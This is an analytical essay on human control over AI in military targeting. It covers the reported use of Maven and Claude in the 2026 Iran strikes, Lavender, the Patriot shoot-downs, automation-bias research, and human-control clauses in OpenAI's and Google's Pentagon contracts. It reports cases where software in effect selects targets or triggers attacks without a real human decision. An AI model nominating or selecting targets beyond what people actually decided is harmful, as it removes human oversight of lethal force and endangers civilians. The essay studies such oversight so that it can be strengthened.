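A minute later the same forty vehicles appear on another screen under the heading "proposed targets". If the analyst moved them there, a human nominated them. But the software may instead copy every launcher to the target list if the model is at least 90% confident in the label. In that case, the model's labels are nominations, even if its supplier sold it as a tool for sorting images.

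Next the model ranks the list. Vehicle 17 comes third because it is loaded and ready to fire, and vehicle 31 comes last because it is parked beside a farmhouse. The model proposes artillery for most of the launchers and a large bomb for vehicle 31. The weapons specialist should examine the choice of a bomb carefully, since it would probably destroy the farmhouse too.

The commander and the lawyer go through the entries, approve 34, reject four near the farm and ask for another look at two. A human has now selected 34 targets. If the software instead approved every entry that nobody rejected within ten minutes, the screen might show the same 34 approvals, but the software would have made the selection and the commander would have had only a veto.

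Finally, an officer orders the gunners to fire. If the software instead sends a firing command as soon as an entry becomes "approved", no separate human decision to fire remains. If the timer is also running, an entry can go from proposal to attack while no one in the cell is paying attention to the list.

The assess step can start the process again. A model's report that vehicle 17 is still moving is a detection, but its recommendation of a second strike is a nomination. If a cell treats the first approval as covering the second strike, it has let the model select the target.

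### Maven and the war in Iran

Real systems combine several of these grades. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 as a small experiment to help analysts search drone footage, and according to Al-Monitor (2026), it grew into a system for targeting and managing battles. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over.

The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting software in detail. In 2024 the version for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and people check the labels. A user can pick a detected object, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. An algorithm can propose and rank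 the weapons. Maven's software therefore detects possible targets and matches weapons to them, while the user decides what to attack and gives the order.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says was ten times what had been possible before Maven existed. By 9 April they had struck more than 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. On that account, Maven was also nominating and ranking targets.

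Claude's role inside Maven is less certain. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which relies on *The Economist*'s Shashank Joshi, describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets. A *Washington Post* report, relayed by Hvylya, said that Maven, powered by Claude, suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Both accounts could be accurate, because the *Post* was describing the whole system.

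The difference matters a lot for a licence because Anthropic licenses Claude and not Maven. Suppose an image-recognition model finds a launcher and Claude drafts the message that recommends striking it. One way to decide whether Claude nominated the launcher is to compare the target list before and after Claude's output. If the launcher was already on the list, Claude only relayed a proposal. If an officer asked what to strike next and Claude picked that launcher out of thousands of detections, Claude made the nomination. The second case is plausible because a former Maven technology chief, cited by CSIS, said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time.

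On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts go up to 175. According to Defense One, the building had been part of a neighbouring military base until a fence separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record to reflect the change.

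Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so AI's role in the strike is still unresolved, and no public evidence shows that Claude played a part. According to the partisan newsletter Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

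If Bloomberg and Petraeus are both right, software nominated the school as a target and a human selected it. That would not have broken a clause that only required a human to select each target.

### Long lists, missile defence and approval in advance

Suppose the model nominates 400 vehicles and the strike cell has time to examine only the top 40. The commander considers each one properly and rejects several. A human has selected everything the cell attacks, so the model's role is still ranking. But its ranking also determined which 360 vehicles nobody considered, and some of those may have been just as useful to attack and much further from any houses. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, make the general point that software that prioritises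 targets influences which ones its user sees and focuses on.

The model is selecting targets if the cell attacks the top forty entries on the list simply because they rank highest. A drafter can guard against this by requiring a separate decision on each entry. Approving the list as a whole, or choosing where to cut it off, should not count as deciding on each entry.

Defence against incoming fire has the opposite problem, because there is hardly time to decide anything. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target, but typically has very little time to do so. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, quotes a former operator who thought such involvement was reaching the limits of human reaction time. The Patriot missile system has a setting that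 determines whether the operator engages the selected target (manual mode) or the system does so by itself ("auto-fire" mode).

Boardman and McNeish, scientists at Britain's defence laboratory, accept in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that nobody can supervise some systems in real time, such as those used for close-range defence. People then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and how the system may act and by deciding what should make it stop. This suggests that a contract should make an explicit exception for shooting down incoming munitions. If it instead counted the operator's button press as human control, the same argument could be used for a button press that approves forty vehicles as targets.

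Advance approval is harder to classify when the targets are on the ground. Suppose that at midnight the commander approves attacks by the cell on any rocket launcher in the valley until 6 a.m. At 3 a.m. the model labels a vehicle "rocket launcher", and the software passes it to the artillery as an approved target. The model did the same labelling the day before, when its labels only produced an inventory. But now its label determines whether a particular vehicle is attacked, so the model is selecting targets.

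The military can fairly reply that the commander made a real decision and set limits of the kind that Boardman and McNeish describe. But the commander decided about launchers in general, and at three in the morning no human is deciding whether this vehicle is a launcher or a crane truck. The UN Chair's distinction between a class of targets and a specific group is useful here. If the commander had approved the forty launchers that the cell had already examined, the software would only be checking that it had found those same launchers again.

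### Software that a model writes but never runs

All these cases are operational use, in which the model's output goes into a military operation. In development use, the model helps make a product that people later use without the model. The six grades then apply to the finished product, because the model itself produces only code or training data.

A model might write the map display for the strike cell, which would be fairly harmless. But if it also writes the rule that approves every target after ten minutes, the finished software would select targets even though the cell has no language model. Training data can have a similar effect. Suppose a model labels 100,000 pictures of vehicles, and engineers use them to train a small recognition program for an attack drone. If the model labelled tractors with trailers as rocket launchers, the drone may attack a tractor a year later.

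This may already matter in practice for Maven. According to CSIS, neither the government nor its contractors have said publicly whether AI agents write any of Maven's code, but Under Secretary Emil Michael has said Claude is good at coding.

DiNapoli wants policy to pay more attention to the people who design and test military systems. He cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. DiNapoli also cites James Baker's argument that some human is always involved in AI, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. Coding agents have weakened the claim that a human writes the code, so more now depends on the people who test and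 deploy the software.

A clause about using a model "to select or engage targets" would probably not cover any of this work. A ban on all development connected with autonomous weapons would be too broad, because it could stop an engineer from fixing a fault in software that a hundred other products also use. A more practical clause would name the functions. The licensee could promise not to use the model to write, train or test the part of a system that selects targets or releases weapons without a human decision, since whoever asks for such code usually knows what it is for.

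### Spoken orders for a drone swarm

The Pentagon ran a $100 million prize challenge for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The software had to turn a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones. Google advanced in the competition but told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was leaving. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that an internal ethics review had come first, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

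A model that converts "left" into steering commands does not select a target, even if the drones are armed. If the commander says "strike the second launcher from the bridge", a human has selected the target and ordered the attack, and the model translates the order into commands for the drones. The model could misunderstand the order, which would be a dangerous fault, but it would not have made the decision to attack.

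The order "Clear the orchard", by contrast, leaves somebody or something to work out which objects to attack, how many drones to send to each and what to do about a vehicle that arrives late. If the model turns the order into a list of tasks and the drones carry them out without further approval, the model has selected the targets, and its instructions may also start the attack. DiNapoli discusses a similar problem with the Air Force's planned robotic wingmen, for which a human pilot is supposed to "call plays". He compares the pilot to an American football coach who calls a play and then watches from the sideline.

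Comparing the order with the resulting instructions can show whether the model added a target. If the drones' tasks include one that nobody could have identified from the commander's words, the commander did not select it. The cell could still use the model for vague orders if the model showed its proposed targets and waited for approval before tasking the drones, because the targets would then be nominations again.

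### Is a line at engagement too late?

The simplest human-control clause would forbid a model from engaging targets but allow everything before that. The command to fire is a definite event that usually leaves a computer record. The clause would also fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which American officers already know.

Blanchard and Bruun give a reason to treat engagement differently. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing target lists, carrying out the mission and assessing it. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, and one that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. Decision-support systems can operate in all four phases, but their mistakes cause harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. A licence that draws the line at engagement keeps that human involved.

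But their comparison also contains the main argument against stopping there, which is that the decision to use force can begin when people set goals or draw up lists, long before anything fires. Speed and excessive trust can reduce the human to passively approving recommendations, and the two researchers warn that a decision-support system may then become a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They also mention experimental programmes that connect such systems directly to fire control, so that the software can aim a weapon for its user. DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap here and wants meaningful human control to apply to developing and selecting targets as well as engaging them.

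The disagreement is mostly about what the last human in the process contributes. A clause that draws the line at engagement protects something important if the person who gives the order to fire has looked at the target and can refuse, but very little if that person knows only that software has marked the target "approved". Blanchard and Bruun leave the policy question open. They think governments could defensibly add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks about it or take no special approach.

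### The case against a line at nomination

A licensor worried about this could forbid its model to nominate targets at all. The military could reasonably reply that analysts have too much information to go through unaided. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Maven's first director, Drew Cukor, recalled that before such systems people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about twenty soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 people. An army that gave up nominations would lose much of this saving in time and staff, and might miss chances to destroy enemy launchers before they fired.

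Nominating a target also does not kill anyone by itself. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One, and staff are supposed to check each proposal against the law and the no-strike list. Blanchard and Bruun note wide agreement that the law of war lets people rely on automated tools for these judgments, within limits. If the strike cell asks which of two launchers it can attack with less risk to the farmhouse, the model's answer is a kind of nomination, so a careless ban on nomination could stop the model from helping to protect civilians.

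The ban would also be easy to avoid. A supplier could replace the heading "proposed targets" with "objects of interest" and change nothing else.

The military reply is weaker on speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds and help his forces make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as GZERO Media reported. Staff can use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though each may have received more attention than that, because many people work in parallel and can prepare such targets long beforehand. Still, Defense One's explanation for Minab is that Maven let targets be produced faster than they were verified.

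It is therefore better to apply the prohibition to selection. The model could find, propose and rank targets, but only a human could approve a particular target or a specific group of them. The Pentagon has already accepted a contract that mentions this step. Google's agreement for classified work includes "target selection" in its passage on autonomous weapons, although The Next Web regards that passage as advisory. Proposing and ranking targets would stay lawful and useful under such a clause. However, the licensee should have to record which proposals came from the model and how old the information behind them was; at Minab, the record of the site was at least nine years out of date.

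## When is a human's approval more than a formality?

How well a clause reserving target selection for humans works depends on how carefully they approve targets. An officer who studies a vehicle, doubts that it is a launcher and removes it from the list has controlled the attack, unlike one who clicks "approve" forty times because the software is usually right. The approval record, which stores who approved an attack, when, and on what information, may look much the same in both cases. Boardman and McNeish call the second case "nominal human control", a phrase from the UN talks. The human is there mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame later, and has little influence on what happens.

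One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking. But even a sceptical officer may approve everything, for instance because there is no time to check or because the commander dislikes refusals.

### What an officer needs in order to say no

For an approval to count as control, five things have to be true:

- The officer has enough time to examine this particular target.
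- The officer can check the proposal against information that does not come from the model.
- The officer is competent, which means knowing both the military situation and the mistakes this model tends to make.
- The officer has the authority to refuse, and does not suffer for using it.
- A refusal stops the attack, rather than sending the target to a more willing colleague.

Most of these have a counterpart in six dimensions of control developed by a NATO research team and described by Boardman and McNeish. The dimensions are freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. All six are matters of degree. Independent information is not a separate item, but it can matter more than time. If an officer had spent an hour on the school in Minab with only the outdated intelligence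 record to consult, the building would still have looked like part of a military base.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known account of approval as a formality is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a report on the war in Gaza that relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. The number depended on the army's threshold score, which one senior officer said they lowered on days when they had run out of targets.

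About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The senior officer said he spent 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, and had "zero added value as a human". Somebody still had to assess the expected harm to civilians, but on his account those 20 seconds were the only check on whether Lavender had marked the right person.

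That check did use information from outside Lavender's score, such as the sound of the person's voice, but it could detect only one kind of mistake. The officer said a common error was that a militant had given his phone to a son or an older brother. That person would pass the check because he was male, and listening to his voice for longer would not have helped much.

The lack of time was also avoidable. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At six minutes each, it takes 3,700 hours, which fifty analysts could do in two weeks. Six minutes may well be too little for a decision to kill someone, since the army's earlier procedure for a single senior militant was long and complicated. But the officers described a choice about staffing and priorities, which one of them defended by saying that junior militants were not worth the manpower.

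The senior officer had a better defence, which was that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. An angry or exhausted reviewer may indeed make a list worse. But this only supports relying on a program whose error rate is known, and the 10% figure came from a particular sample. If the army later lowered the threshold, it could no longer assume that the figure held.

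The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

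Part of the disagreement could come from the difference between rules and practice, because officers under pressure can skip an examination that a directive requires. The two sides also disagree about what Lavender is. +972 Magazine's account of it has some support from a 2023 lecture, in which the head of a military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge them without access to the Israeli systems.

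If the six officers are right, training does not prevent people from approving targets almost automatically once their superiors allow it. Their account cannot show how common this was, or how many of the errors a longer review would have caught.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

The public record is much better for two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air defence system destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the human side of the accidents, which Hawley and his colleagues had studied for the Army Research Laboratory. Of the 11 engagements in which US Patriot units fired, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and the other two killed three friendly aircrew. Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

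Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not reflect this. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The Army's own investigators criticised the training for its "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias but puts much of the blame on the engineers, trainers and commanders who had prepared the crews over two decades.

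*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the second accident happened despite a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

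The director had the authority to hold fire, and the standby rule gave him a chance to use it. But he either did not know or did not remember what his order would make the system do. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The general who asked for the investigation described the job of watching the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods.

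Automation bias was one of several causes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly" and that weak data links could leave a battery isolated. An operator who doubted a classification would therefore have had little independent information to check it against. Coalition aircraft also made 41,000 flights during those 30 days, while batteries engaged enemy missiles nine times. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny rate of misclassification was likely to cause an accident eventually.

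The case is valuable because it involves real soldiers in combat. But two incidents, each with several causes, can't establish how often a trained operator accepts a wrong recommendation. They do show that training can create the bias as well as reduce it. The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

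### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on reliance on machine advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds and some or all of the aircraft's features were hidden. After answering, participants usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

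Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least AI background (knowledge, familiarity and experience), 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more trusting of it, until they know enough to be more careful. Participants who were better at the task also changed their answer less often after AI advice. The rate was 18% for those who had got every practice round right and more than 25% for those who had got none right.

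These figures count changes that fixed a mistake together with changes that introduced one, so they are not error rates. They also include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so people presumably gave way more often than this when it contradicted them. An additional analysis is more informative because it separates the two kinds of change among people who had done badly in practice. The share that fixed a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

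The 16% deserves some caution because it is a prediction from a fitted curve. On an index of AI background, about three quarters of the participants scored below 0.31 and the highest score was 0.86, so the far end of the curve depends on relatively few people.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the results should apply to military personnel, since fairly junior staff identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. That is plausible for the basic psychology. But a trained officer may have worked with the same system for months, answers to a commander, and knows that a mistake can kill people. These differences could make the officer check the system more or less carefully than a member of the public would. The officer might learn from experience where the system fails, or might stop checking after a long run of correct answers, as with Patriot.

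The experiment's implications for language models are even less clear, because its adviser only gave an identification. A language model can also give reasons, cite reports and answer questions. This gives an officer more to check, but the model can also produce a fluent argument for attacking the wrong building. Horowitz and Kahn mention that such models sometimes cite articles that do not exist.

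An experiment could separate these effects by having trained officers record their own judgment first and then see correct and incorrect nominations, half of them with a written rationale. The key measure would be how often an incorrect nomination changes a correct judgment. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment for new models, since a better model makes fewer mistakes but may write more persuasive rationales for them.

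### Measuring the conditions

Each of the five conditions suggests something that an army could measure. The numbers below are illustrations, not proposed contract limits.

Time is the easiest. Three officers on an eight-hour shift have 3 × 8 × 60 = 1,440 minutes in total. If a model nominates 240 targets during the shift, they can spend six minutes on each. If it nominates 4,320, they have 20 seconds each, the same as the Israeli officer reported. Both figures are upper limits because they assume the officers do nothing but review targets. If two officers have to review every target separately, each review can take only half as long.

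A commander can do this calculation before the shift starts, and it shows that officers could not manage 4,320 nominations however diligent they are. It is much weaker evidence of what the officers did, because an average of six minutes may consist of two hours on one difficult case and very little on the others. A minimum review time is also easy to get around. If the software locks the "approve" button for three minutes, an officer can read something else until it unlocks.

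An exercise measures attention more directly. Suppose the organisers add 40 invalid targets to the list, such as a crane truck labelled "rocket launcher" or a site whose record is ten years old. If the officers refuse 30 of them, the detection rate is 75%. Because 40 is a small sample, the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result) is wide, from roughly 60% to 86%. Catching 120 out of 160 would give the same rate with an interval of about 68% to 81%.

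Suppose 10% of the 240 nominations in a shift are wrong. Officers who catch 75% of these 24 mistakes would approve the other six, or between about three and ten based on the interval from the smaller exercise. With 4,320 nominations, the same detection rate would let 108 mistakes through, and officers with 20 seconds for each target would probably catch fewer than 75%.

Officers could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the organisers also have to count how many valid targets the officers refuse. The planted mistakes must resemble the ones the model makes, because an obvious mistake, such as targeting a hospital with a red cross on its roof, tests very little. Officers are also likely to be more alert in an exercise than after weeks of quiet nights on deployment. Planting invalid targets in ordinary shifts would solve that problem, but it would require a separate block that makes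 it impossible for a planted target to reach a weapon.

An army can take the refusal rate straight from the approval records, but the rate means little without a separate estimate of the model's errors. Suppose the officers refuse two of the 240 nominations. If the model is wrong once in a hundred times, attentive officers would refuse about that many. If it is wrong once in ten times, the officers have missed at least 22 mistakes. Requiring a minimum rate would be worse, since officers could meet it by rejecting a few good targets at random. A sudden change in the rate is more useful. If refusals drop from 8% to 1% in a month while the model and the fighting stay much the same, somebody should find out why.

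As evidence that the officer had independent information, the software can log whether they opened another source, such as the original drone footage, before approving. But the officer may open a file without studying it, and two sources may both go back to the same old record. The organisers of an exercise can check for these problems by planting a mistake that only one source reveals. They can test competence by asking officers beforehand which kinds of vehicle the model will confuse.

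Authority is harder to measure because pressure from a commander rarely leaves a record. One sign that an officer lacks it is that many of the targets they refuse come back without new information and are approved by a second officer, so the refusal only delays the attack. An exercise can also include refusals at different moments, some of them after the order to fire, to see whether the attack stops. This test is difficult to pass by only following procedure, since the result depends on whether the simulated weapon fires.

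### Decisions that are faster than people

Some defensive decisions leave no time for this kind of approval. Hawley has doubts about automation but accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles requires it, because operators could not keep up if they had to take part in each engagement. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because no more missiles came.

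The usual reply, which Boardman and McNeish give for close-range defences, is that people can set limits beforehand. Wood (2026) gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. An officer who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when the farmers are at home. Wood argues that such limits make the weapon an extension of the officer's will even if nobody can intervene after launch.

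Wood assumes that the people who use the weapon act in good faith and understand its limitations, and he excludes systems that keep learning during use. The person who sets the limits therefore needs much the same things as the officer who approves a target, including time, competence and reliable information about who is in the area. That person also has to review the limits when the situation changes. Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 its crews faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, as well as safe corridors for returning planes, which limit where the system may fire.

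Speed is also a better excuse in some cases than in others. The enemy sets the deadline when a missile is 30 seconds away, but an army that gives officers 20 seconds per target because their commander wants a longer list can change that limit. A loaded rocket launcher in an orchard falls somewhere between the two, since it may fire while the officer is still looking for a second source. An officer could prepare for that by approving strikes in advance within one stretch of the valley for one hour, after checking that no crane trucks or farm vehicles are there. The software would still select the launcher, so the clause would need an exception for this case.

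## What do existing contracts and licences say?

The human-control clauses made public so far are far simpler than the five conditions for a real approval. None of the known terms in military AI contracts sets a review time, requires independent information or protects an officer who refuses a target. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every Department of War contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A human-control clause in such a contract matters only if it restricts a use that the law allows.

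Companies used to avoid having to define human control by imposing broader bans. OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024. Google's AI principles excluded weapons until February 2025, as The Next Web recounts.

### OpenAI's conditional ban

OpenAI published the key passage of its agreement in February 2026. It lets the Department use the system for all lawful purposes. Under the human-control clause, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but this ban applies only in "any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The passage also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, citing the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

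The published text does not define "independently direct". "Direct" would probably cover a model that steers an armed drone or assigns it a target, but "independently" is harder to interpret. Suppose a commander says "clear the orchard" and leaves the model to choose which vehicles its drones attack. OpenAI could argue that the model directed the drones independently, because no human picked any of the vehicles. The Department could reply that the model was carrying out a commander's order. The clause gives no test for choosing between these readings, such as whether the model added a target that no human had named.

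The passage cites the directive, so "autonomous weapons" presumably has the directive's meaning. If so, the ban does not apply when an officer approves forty vehicles as targets in two minutes and the army fires ordinary missiles at them, because those missiles are semi-autonomous under the directive.

The rest of the sentence, which is more useful for decision support, forbids using the system to "assume other high-stakes decisions" for which the same rules require a human decision-maker's approval. Pentagon policy reportedly still requires humans to select all targets. If so, software that approves every listed target nobody rejects within ten minutes would be taking over a decision that policy reserves for a person. An officer who approves the whole list with one click would still comply, because a human approved it.

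Both halves of the sentence depend on some other rule. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, but it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a government lawyer could argue that judgment is not control. The directive also allows the radar-hunting drone after senior review. If an OpenAI model guided that drone to a radar and no operator approved the strike, the clause would probably permit it, since no policy requires a human to control that step. Skipping the senior review would break the directive, but it would not in itself mean that human control was missing, so OpenAI would have to rely on the opening words of the passage, which mention "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

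If no rule requires human control, the ban on directing autonomous weapons forbids nothing. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) come close to concluding that it forbids nothing even under today's rules. They read the sentence containing the ban as a limit followed by an exception that restores the permission for all lawful purposes. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who had called the additions to "all lawful use" "window dressing".

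That goes slightly too far. A use can be lawful and still violate Department policy, and the clause makes such a use a breach of contract. This gives OpenAI grounds to object if the Department ignores its own directive, which an outside company would not normally have. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld also quote, accepts that this contract requires the Department to follow its policies, but objects that the Department can change them whenever it wants.

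OpenAI's public promise is broader than its contract. The company's red lines rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Unlike the contract, they don't include the word "independently" or any condition about other rules. If that wording were in the contract, it would restrict the Department much more than the term it signed.

### Can a contract freeze a policy?

OpenAI's answer to Bullock is that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Department must therefore keep to the current standards even if the government later changes them. When a user on X asked where the contract provides for this, Katrina Mulligan, who heads the company's national security partnerships, replied that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. The question began to matter in practice in June, when President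 Trump ordered an update of the directive.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that the wording does not achieve this. Courts normally judge a use by the law in force when it occurs. For example, in 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free lifetime passes to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Mottleys could no longer enforce the promise.

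A closer case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Court held that this included statutes passed later. Drafters who want the opposite result use a freezing clause, which fixes the law as it stood at signing. Such clauses appear mostly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI's published passage does not include one. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that one would work against the US government. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable when its public and general acts affect its own contracts.

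Their reading of the text is convincing. An undated reference to "applicable law" ordinarily means whatever law applies at the time, and OpenAI's private intent does not change that unless the Department shared it. OpenAI's best reply is that the sentence about testing gives a date after the directive's number. Howard and Versweyveld regard that sentence as merely describing the directive, but a description would not need an exact date, and "must undergo" sounds like a duty. A court might therefore hold the Department to the 2023 testing standard. But the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, which suggests that the drafters knew how to specify a version and did not do so there.

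The argument that a freeze could not work is weaker. The Mottleys lost because Congress had made it illegal to keep the promise. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a future directive will allow more than today's. The Department could legally keep using one company's model under the older, stricter standard, just as a tenant can promise not to keep a dog that the law allows. It could still change its policy for everything else. *Winstar* also gives OpenAI some support. The new law in that case took effect, but the Court held the government liable to the banks for breaking its promise.

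OpenAI did get the Department to clarify part of the agreement. On 2 March, the day Howard and Versweyveld published their article, OpenAI announced additional wording that explicitly forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans. The announcement contained no new wording on weapons.

Even a successful freeze would preserve fairly little, because OpenAI would be holding the Department to a standard that already allows the radar-hunting drone.

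### What cloud-only deployment rules out

OpenAI also relies on the deal being limited to the cloud. It believes fully autonomous weapons would require "edge deployment", in which the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone. The company is therefore confident that the Department cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons.

Some weapons need their software on board. A drone that loses its radio link to jamming cannot reach a distant server, and an interceptor with seconds to react has little time to wait for a large language model to respond.

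But under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if no operator has to intervene after activation, wherever the software runs. A drone that circles for six hours has time to send a picture to a server and receive an answer. Selecting artillery targets is easier still. A cloud-hosted model could mark vehicles as "approved", and other software could send the order to the guns. The model could also write targeting code, or label training images for a small recognition program that runs on the drone. Cloud-only deployment excludes weapons that must work without a connection, but for other weapons OpenAI depends on its contract and safeguards.

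Of the four conditions for an enforceable term, OpenAI's agreement best meets observation, because the company runs its own safeguards on the traffic. Attribution is simpler than in a long supply chain because the Department is the other party. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract after a violation. The agreement is weakest on determinacy, because identifying a breach depends on how clear the rule requiring human control is, and the Department writes many of those rules itself.

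### Google's "should not"

Google signed its deal for classified work with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract is not public, so outsiders must rely on press reports such as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. The parties also agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons, "including target selection", that lack "appropriate human oversight and control".

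"Not intended for" describes a purpose without committing the buyer to anything. A ladder's maker may state on the label that it is not intended as scaffolding. This warns the buyer and may help the maker if somebody falls, but the buyer can still use it that way without breaking a promise. "Should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "will not". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

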